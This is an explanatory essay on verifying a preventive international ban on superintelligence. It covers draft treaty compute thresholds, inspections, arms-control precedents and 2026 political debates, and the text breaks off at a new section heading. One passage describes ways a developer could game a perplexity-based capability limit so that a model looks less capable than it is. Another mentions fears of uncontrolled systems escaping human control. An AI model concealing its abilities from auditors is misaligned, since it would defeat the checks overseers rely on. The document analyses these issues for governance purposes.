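# Verifying a preventive ban on superintelligence, compared with arms control for existing weapons

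## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit and who would check it

A preventive ban on superintelligence is a proposed international prohibition on building artificial intelligence (AI) substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It is preventive because states would agree to it before anyone has built such a system. Most of its advocates fear that developers could not control a superintelligence, and some expect human extinction if anyone builds one with present methods. Others might back a ban because they fear mass unemployment or a rival state building superintelligence first.

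A state that signs such a ban gives up pursuing superintelligence while its rivals might secretly continue, so it will want evidence that they are complying. Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Arms control has decades of experience with verification, mostly of missiles, warheads and factories that already existed when the treaties came into force. Verifying a superintelligence ban would involve checking less tangible things, which depend on how developers make advanced AI models.

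### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It consists of an enormous list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. In training, a computer sets these numbers by running the model on a piece of data, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the numbers slightly, and repeating this a vast number of times. Developers usually begin with a long run on a very large and general body of data (pre-training), then use shorter runs to shape the model for particular uses (post-training). Once the weights are fixed, anyone who holds them can run the model. Running the model is called inference, and it happens every time a user asks a chatbot a question.

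Training an AI model requires data, algorithms and computing power. The computing power comes from specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second (FLOP/s). An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so one chip working alone would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 operations. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, and a treaty can use this unit to add up different makes of hardware.

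Most proposals for a ban focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to detect and can be copied and sent anywhere. Chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Computation is also roughly linked to ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that a model's performance rises with the computation used to train it, with occasional surprising leaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls computation an indirect but pragmatic stand-in for risk. Regulators can measure computation and apply a numerical threshold before a model exists, whereas tests require a finished model and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

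Computation becomes a worse stand-in for ability over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. Historically, the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before. A limit on computation therefore permits more capable models every year unless someone lowers it or slows research on algorithms.

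### The most detailed draft

The fullest text of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California whose researchers have long argued that superintelligence would probably be fatal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They present their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revisit.

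Article I of the draft forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try to. That ban alone would be nearly impossible to police, because inspectors cannot observe a laboratory's aims and nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. The draft therefore presumes that any AI development that exceeds the numerical limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose.

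The main limits are on training. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report it beforehand, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The run can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, have approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

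A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. Because no treaty can recall those copies, the lower limit is meant to forbid large-scale improvement of them.

The draft's limits are tight enough that they would have prohibited V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was close to the state of the art in August 2025 and was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits below existing practice because they do not know at what scale danger begins and want a margin in case algorithms improve.

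Under the hardware rule, any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be open to monitoring and sit in a declared facility, meaning one that its owner has reported to the verifying body. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would just fit under the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. Chips in different buildings still count as one group if fast network links join them or if they work on the same task.

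The number 16 follows from the training limits. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which monitoring begins, and two years to do 10^24, the prohibited scale. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold quickly, but would take years to reach the prohibited one.

Limits on chips would not stop algorithms from improving, so the draft also restricts research. The prohibited or supervised subjects include better ways of training general-purpose models, methods of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that, at the historical rate of progress, ordinary consumer computers would eventually suffice for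 dangerous training, and no one could or should monitor all of those. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft would still let people use existing models and let chip factories produce for declared facilities. The verifying body could also exempt such things as self-driving cars from the training limits. The draft's commentary acknowledges that as long as large data centres exist, a government that decides to break out of the agreement already has the hardware. If the parties instead scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors judged that monitoring could make up for this difference.

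The focus on training also assumes that existing models cannot do AI research well enough for their everyday use to matter. In August 2025 it was not obvious that they could, but each new generation of models since then has made the assumption harder to rely on. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do much of that research, the parties would have to control inference as well, with more intrusive checks.

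### Who would do the checking

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would handle the daily work of registers, inspections and technical definitions. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because the two countries lead in AI and no ban could work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Other states are therefore supposed to join, and members could not legally supply AI chips to states that stay out.

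An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but more closely resembles a United Nations body. A new international agency would oversee the limits under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Checking in either version begins with declarations, in which each state reports what it has and where. Each party would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives the other side specific claims to check. It also makes even a single undeclared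 cluster a violation, regardless of what its owner was doing with it.

On-site inspectors visit a declared facility, or stay there permanently, and check directly whether what they find matches the register. If one party suspects a violation at another's unregistered site, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. Under the 2025 draft, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

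A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. Because the United States and China are the council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The earlier version required only a majority of the fifteen members, so no single state could have stopped an inspection. The change may well make the agreement easier for the two countries to sign, but neither would have a guaranteed right to inspect the sites it most wants to see.

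Only intelligence remains in that case. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepted signals, which it uses to check another state without that state's help. The term comes from the nuclear treaties of the 1970s, as does the draft's rule that the parties will not interfere with each other's means of observation or deliberately hide things from them. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort on this basis, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered. A blocked inspection would then at least be a warning, which the other side could weigh together with its satellite observations.

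Some violations are hard to detect from overhead, so the draft relies on whistleblowers inside a project to report them. It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and obliges the parties to offer asylum. It does not offer a financial reward, which the commentary notes states might regard as paying their citizens to betray them.

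### Other places to draw the line

Three other proposals set numerical limits for a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds of all four. The two with the highest limits are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing speed into equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

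| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training monitored or licensed above | Cluster monitored or licensed above | Cluster prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
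| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

The second row should be read with some caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition, while Al Ramiah and colleagues, in discussing thresholds, give it as an example of an initial ceiling above which developers would face closer scrutiny. If 10^25 FLOP were a prohibition, developers could still train models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, or of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not much larger ones.

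A limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than the one in the first row and over 300 times what DeepSeek used for V3. Licensed developers could go on building larger models for some time, and the ban would affect only the very largest projects. Miotti and Aguirre would cap the size of any single cluster, whereas Scher and colleagues would let a declared data centre grow to any size under supervision. The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* applies to running models, so it also limits how much work a finished AI can do at once.

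Aguirre's sequence of steps also differs. In his example, the American government first asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there to stop training runs that might exceed the limit. It then holds talks with other countries and says it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps.

The proposals also count computation differently. In Aguirre's scheme, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model must add the computation used in its original training to the total, and one who trains a small model on a larger model's output must add the computation used to train the larger model. Developers therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages, but an inspector must know a model's whole history to check its total.

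Raising or lowering the compute limit makes verification easier in some ways and harder in others. At the rate that takes 16 H100s two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a secret facility with 10,000 of them would pass that level in little more than a day, 10^25 in about twelve days, and 10^27 in over three years. A high limit therefore gives inspectors time, and a cheat who wants to be quick must build a very large facility. A low limit catches smaller projects and leaves a wider margin before anything dangerous exists, but inspectors must then look for much smaller facilities.

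The difference between the proposals also changes over time. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Inspectors who start with the high limit will therefore eventually have to look for small clusters, unless the ban also restricts research. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than its predecessors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the Technical Body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed.

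### The political situation in December 2026

No government has adopted any of this. The public campaign took shape in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. By September 2026 there were bills in the United States and Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected them with growing fears of systems escaping human control.

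The American bill, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reported on 23 September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Its definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, as well as any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government answered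 that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. When a peer asked about talks with other governments on international regulation of superintelligence, the reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described cooperation on measuring and evaluating advanced models and did not mention a prohibition. The House of Commons returned to the subject on 26 October, when Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, was due to press for an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

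The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese side stressed that AI should stay under human control. None of this limits training or chips. At most, the dialogue and incident channel might later lead to verification.

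### The tasks that follow

The draft can be read as a list of jobs for inspectors and intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the hardware jobs by where a chip might be. Someone has to track new chips from the factory into a declared data centre, find existing chips that their owners have not reported, and make sure that nobody uses chips in declared facilities for prohibited training. These jobs depend on each other, since even perfect supervision of declared chips achieves little if a rival has a large stock of undeclared ones.

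Their scheme deliberately leaves out two further jobs. One is monitoring restricted research, which may involve only a few people and quite ordinary computers. The other is detecting a violation while other states can still stop it. Detection must take less time than the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the prohibited result after deciding to break the rules. No one knows the breakout time for a superintelligence.

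## Why showing that something was never built differs from counting weapons

Inspectors have to show different things under different kinds of treaty. Under a ceiling, they check that each state has no more than the permitted number of weapons. Under an elimination treaty, they check that states have destroyed the weapons they agreed to give up. Under a preventive ban, they have to establish that nobody has ever created the prohibited thing. Treaties often combine these tasks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, accepts the nuclear weapons of five states and works as a preventive ban for its other members.

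| | Checking a ceiling | Checking the destruction of a stock | Checking that nobody has created anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an object to count? | Yes | Yes, until its destruction | No |
| Do inspectors know its signature? | Yes | Yes | Partly for large training runs, not for superintelligence itself |
| Is there an agreed baseline? | The permitted number | The declared stock, which may be incomplete | Zero, but with no agreed test of what would count as one |
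| How much cheating is tolerable? | Often a small percentage | Little, if a few weapons matter | Perhaps none |
| Can the other side reverse a failure? | Usually, by building more weapons | Often, by rearming | Perhaps not |

Observers can recognise a missile from outside by its signature, meaning traces such as its length or the heat of its exhaust. A finished superintelligence might have almost no signature. If it resembled today's models, it would be a file of weights. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody can search a country for a file, so inspectors would have to detect the work of making it, which needs chips, electricity and people.

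A baseline of zero does have one political advantage. If no state has a superintelligence, none has to give one up first, although the country with the best AI companies would still give up its lead. In 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put all development of atomic energy under an international authority, the United States already had bombs and meant to keep them until the controls worked. According to Krass's *Verification* (1985), the first important dispute with the Soviet Union was about how the control measures would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and the amount of inspection came second.

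The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how verification changes once the weapons are gone. By 1 June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed a whole class of ground-based missiles, along with their launchers and support structures, as Richter recounts in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Inspectors, who until then had missiles to count, now had to make sure that nobody was producing new ones, and the treaty allowed inspections for only ten more years. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, which according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020) left the treaty vulnerable, and after 2010 the United States became aware of a Russian violation.

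By 1991, the missiles banned by the INF Treaty had been destroyed, and inspectors were checking that no new ones were made. A preventive ban on superintelligence would start with that task, but its inspectors would know much less about what to look for. The INF inspectors had handled the missiles and knew which factories had made them, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows what sort of project would produce one.

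### How much cheating a treaty can bear

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, argued that flawless inspection was neither possible nor necessary. Experience since then supports at least the first point. Even some of the most successful agreements, such as the bans on chemical and biological weapons, have had violators, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. Governments have had to decide which violations matter.

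The best-known standard for adequate verification comes from Paul Nitze, an American Cold War arms negotiator. He considered verification good enough if one side could detect any militarily significant violation of the limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a file from the INF Treaty debate, contains nearly the same standard: to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". It adds that this ability also deters the other side from cheating.

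Nitze's defence of the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee illustrates the test. According to the report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles in its vast territory, but said it could keep a secret force large enough to matter only at great cost and risk. Such a force would also become less reliable over time, because the Soviet Union could not flight-test the missiles without being seen.

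That last argument does not carry over well to AI. A developer can test a model inside the building where it was trained, without producing anything like a missile's trail. Chips do wear out, so a secret data centre slowly loses capacity unless its owner can replace them, but better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate of threefold a year, a hidden cluster that lost a tenth of its chips annually would still be about 2.7 times as useful after a year. Unlike hidden missiles, hidden chips may therefore become more useful over time, unless the ban also slows research.

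Even with missiles, people disagreed about which violations were significant. In *The Verification Issue*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that the prospect of detection had not deterred them. Its main examples were a new long-range missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radars. Others thought that one disputed radar, at Krasnoyarsk, clearly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. According to the preface to Krass's book, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. The same will probably happen with AI. A small secret cluster may seem far less alarming to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away than to someone who expects it next year.

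In a 1960 article on comprehensive arms limitation in the journal *Daedalus*, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that the fewer weapons a treaty allows, the more inspection it needs. This idea became known as Wiesner's curve.

The curve rises because, as the limit on warheads falls, a violation that matters involves fewer of them, so inspectors must be better at finding each one. Suppose two states agree on equal arsenals, and a secret advantage of 10% is the smallest that matters. To gain it, a state that cheats must hide 100 warheads if the limit is 1,000, 10 if the limit is 100, and one if the limit is 10. Suppose also that inspectors find each hidden warhead independently with probability *p*, and want a 90% chance of finding at least one in any violation that matters. The chance of finding at least one of *k* hidden warheads is 1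 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so *p* must be about 2.3% if 100 are hidden, about 21% if 10 are hidden, and 90% if only one is.

Large arsenals also make cheating less dangerous, however well inspection works. If each side has hundreds of warheads on submarines that the other cannot find, 20 extra warheads hidden in a Soviet forest would not let Moscow escape retaliation. They would break the treaty but barely change what either side can do. If neither side has any warheads, secretly building 20 would make one side a nuclear power and leave the other defenceless.

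A ban on superintelligence has no such margin for error. If its advocates are right about the danger, one completed project would be enough to cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. The ban also permits no superintelligences, so a violation would not be a small addition to a legal stock.

A total ban does make violations easier to prove, though. Finding a single missile is enough, whereas under a ceiling that missile may be one the treaty permits. The draft by Scher and colleagues gets the same benefit for chips by making any large undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

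A secret AI project may also be easier to find than a single hidden warhead because it leaves many traces. It has to buy or divert chips, draw power, occupy a building, hire specialists and communicate with them. If an intelligence service had only a 30% chance of noticing each of these five traces, and the chances were independent, it would have an 83% chance of noticing at least one. But the chances may not be independent, since a government that is good at concealing chip purchases is probably good at concealing the building too. If the five traces were perfectly correlated, the chance would fall to 30%.

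### Whether zero would be stable

Even perfect inspection would not settle whether a world without a weapon is a safe one. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of modern deterrence theory, doubted that it would be for nuclear weapons. He set out the case most bluntly in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*

Schelling concluded that a world without nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than one with moderate, well-protected arsenals, where a small head start gives no one an advantage. States can destroy bombs but not the knowledge of how to make them, so he expected former nuclear powers to keep plans, materials and trained people ready to rebuild quickly. In a serious crisis, each would worry that the other had already started. A few bombs are decisive against an opponent who has none, so the first to finish could coerce its rival or destroy the rival's facilities.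 Neither could safely wait, and any war between them might become a race to rearm.

The writer Jonathan Schell drew an optimistic conclusion from the same facts. He argued in the 1980s that the capacity to rebuild could itself deter cheating, since a violator would know that its victims could soon have bombs too. Both men agreed that disarmed states would be able to rearm, but they disagreed about whether this would restrain those states or make them panic. The answer depends largely on how much the first state to rearm could do before the others caught up.

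Superintelligence looks worse than Schelling's case in several ways. Under the draft of Scher and colleagues, large data centres would stay in daily use, whereas a disarmed nuclear state might have mothballed its bomb factories. The lead could also matter more. A state with three bombs is dangerous until its opponents build their own, but a state that controlled a superintelligence might use it to stop them from ever catching up. The length of the race would also be harder to predict. Engineers who have built a nuclear weapon can estimate how long another would take, but nobody can make that estimate for superintelligence, and a government that fears the worst will assume the time is short.

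On the other hand, nuclear weapons do not usually kill the people who build them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the treaty, called this a basic difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that its developers cannot control would kill them along with everyone else. If every government believed this, none would have much to gain from cheating, and the ban would need much less verification than a ban on nuclear weapons.

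But not all governments and companies believe it, and a state might cheat simply because it thinks it would succeed where others would fail. A government that expects a rival to build a superintelligence anyway also gains no safety by abstaining, because an uncontrolled system is just as deadly when someone else builds it. The danger to the builder therefore discourages cheating mainly among states that already believe the others are complying.

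### Drawing conclusions from silence

If inspectors and spies look for a secret project and find nothing, how much that should reassure a government depends on how likely the project seemed beforehand and how likely the search was to find it if it existed. If the government can put numbers on both, it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how likely it is that the project exists despite the failed search.

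Suppose the government thought there was a 20% chance of a secret project, and its methods would detect one 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, 20 would contain a project, and the search would find 16 of those and miss 4. Leaving false alarms aside for now, it would also find nothing in the 80 cases without a project. So the search would find nothing in 84 cases, 4 of which contain a project. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a project from 20% to 4/84, or about 4.8%.

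If the search detects only half of all projects, it misses 10 of the 20. It then finds nothing in 90 worlds, 10 of which contain a project, so an 11% chance of a project remains. The table gives this remaining chance for other starting probabilities.

| Probability before the search | 50% detection | 80% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
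| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

If a government initially thinks a secret project is as likely as not, inspections that find nothing must have a 95% chance of detecting one to lower its estimate to 4.8%. A less suspicious government reaches the same estimate with an 80% chance of detection. Two governments can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the ban is working, even when they see the same inspection results. The more suspicious government will demand more intrusive inspections, which its rival is less inclined to allow.

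Repeating the search helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. If each year's search has an independent 80% chance of finding a hidden project, a second year of finding nothing lowers the estimated chance that one exists from 4.8% to 1%. But the 80% might instead mean that inspectors know how to find four out of five possible projects, and the fifth is hidden by a method they have not thought of. In that case, repeating the search adds nothing. The estimate also doesn't stay low without further searches, because a state that had no project last year may start one this year.

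The search can also raise false alarms. Suppose it finds something suspicious in one innocent world out of ten, such as an undeclared data centre that turns out to be streaming films. Of the 80 innocent worlds, 8 now produce an alarm, alongside the 16 real detections, so a third of all alarms are false. A search that finds nothing is still nearly as reassuring as before, leaving a 5.3% chance of a violation. The main problem is that a government has to decide how to respond to an alarm without knowing whether it is real.

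Counting weapons under a ceiling is easier than showing that something was never built, because inspectors get positive evidence. They can visit a base, confirm that it holds the forty missiles the state declared, and repeat the check the next year. Hidden missiles could still exist elsewhere, but each correct declaration makes the state's other declarations a little easier to believe. A state that has never built a superintelligence has no such count for inspectors to confirm. It can only open its data centres and factories and hope that inspectors accept what they see as evidence of compliance.

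Whether 4.8% is low enough depends on what a government thinks would happen if it were wrong. Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off that Schelling's argument raises. Suppose a government values the present situation at 0, a superintelligence that it builds and controls at +1, one that a rival builds and controls at −5, and one that nobody controls at −10. The government also believes that any builder has an 80% chance of keeping control, and that it would finish before its rival if it started now.

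Building is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. If the government is certain that its rival is abstaining, it will abstain too. If it is certain that the rival is building, abstaining is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6, so building is better. The two options are equally good when the probability of a secret rival project is 1.2/6, or 20%. If a government started with that estimate, a search that found nothing would make abstaining the better choice, whether the detection rate was 80% or 50%.

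If the government is 90% confident of control instead of 80%, building is worth only −0.1 and a rival's project −5.5, so the tipping point drops to 1.8%, and neither 4.8% nor 11% is good enough. Above about 91%, the government prefers to build whatever its rival does, and verification alone cannot sustain the ban. This is a toy model, and real governments do not assign numbers to catastrophe. But it suggests that a ban would need better verification if research on controlling AI seemed to be succeeding, even if it was not.

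### What the ban would have to name

All of this assumes that inspectors know what they are looking for. Scharre and Lamberth consider clear lines between what is permitted and what is forbidden essential to arms control, and they cite the bans on gas and blinding lasers as simple rules that states understood. A ban on superintelligence could draw its line at an outcome, a measured capability, or the inputs that go into a model.

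Some critics think a ban on superintelligence cannot draw a workable line between what it prohibits and what it allows. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford, summed up his objection in the subtitle of *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026): "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." States have agreed to ban weapons before anyone had deployed them, so the subtitle is wrong as a general rule, but Kaplan's underlying argument is stronger. He says intelligence is a collection of different abilities that cannot be measured on one scale, and that no test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones. He also argues that no one can tell research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. In his view, the only effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from the market.

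*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer with some sympathy for a ban, reaches a similar view of one common kind of definition. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. The essay points out that such a rule cannot be applied until the harm has happened, and that after an extinction nobody would be left to apply it. The clause in the Sanders and Casar bill on systems able to destroy humanity has a milder version of this problem, since a regulator could hardly be sure a system had that ability without testing the finished system.

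The usual reply is to ban the inputs instead. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer and can brake. A treaty that prohibits large training runs does not need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply. The lawyer's essay recommends the same approach, with crisp thresholds and strict liability, under which a developer is liable for reaching a dangerous preliminary stage even if it neither intended nor caused harm. According to the essay, nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

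Jerry Kaplan treats a halt to all related research as so extreme that it discredits the idea of a ban. Scher and colleagues openly accept much of that halt, although their draft would leave existing models in use.

Kaplan raises a separate objection to monitoring inputs. Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that satellites can easily track the data centres that train powerful models. Kaplan replies that a large data centre might just as well be mining bitcoin, processing shopping orders or running video calls. This is a fair objection to inferring a violation from satellite images alone, but it is weaker against a rule that requires owners to declare their chips and admit inspectors, because inspectors would then need the images only to decide where to look.

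A more serious drawback is that, as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI call it governance misspecification when a rule relies on a proxy, such as a compute threshold, that no longer serves the rule's purpose. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

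A limit on measured capability would avoid that drift because it applies to what a model can do, however it was built. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that testers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, find it increasingly difficult to find something to measure for abilities that matter to AI research.

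One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. OpenAI proposed it on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use it to compare their models and agree on shared safety standards. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

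Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their limits would also loosen as safety methods improved, so the proposal would control the pace of development rather than impose a ban. But a treaty that did impose a ban could also use perplexity as its measure. Perplexity would reflect improvements in pre-training algorithms that a limit on computation misses, and developers can watch the loss fall during a run and stop before it crosses the limit.

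Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss is easy to game and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems by being rewarded for good answers. A cap on loss, he added, would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

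Figures from OpenAI's models support the first of those objections. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's own graph gives GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 similar perplexity scores, although nearly three years separate them. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from sources other than lower perplexity, and a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed it.

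A developer could game the perplexity limit by making a model look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it passes any limit. An auditor would spot this at once, but a developer could use subtler tricks, such as changing how the model splits text into tokens or training it to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden.

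They still favour the proposal, with a competent third party to judge compliance, and think a shared test text would make scores comparable between companies. They worry more that developers could keep finding better algorithms without using them in a large run. If a developer later broke the agreement, or somebody stole the algorithms, capabilities could jump. Under a treaty between rival states, this progress would shorten the breakout time even while every declared model complied.

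Auditors can measure perplexity only on a model they have access to. That may be enough for companies that have agreed to inspection. A government with a secret project would not submit its model for testing, so the other side would have to look for the project's chips, power supply and people.

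## How limits on existing weapons have been verified

American and Soviet negotiators began with checks that needed no cooperation and took about two decades to agree on cooperative ones. Both sides already had the missiles, bombers and launchers being limited, so once they started exchanging lists of these weapons, each could verify the other's list.

### From satellites to the factory gate

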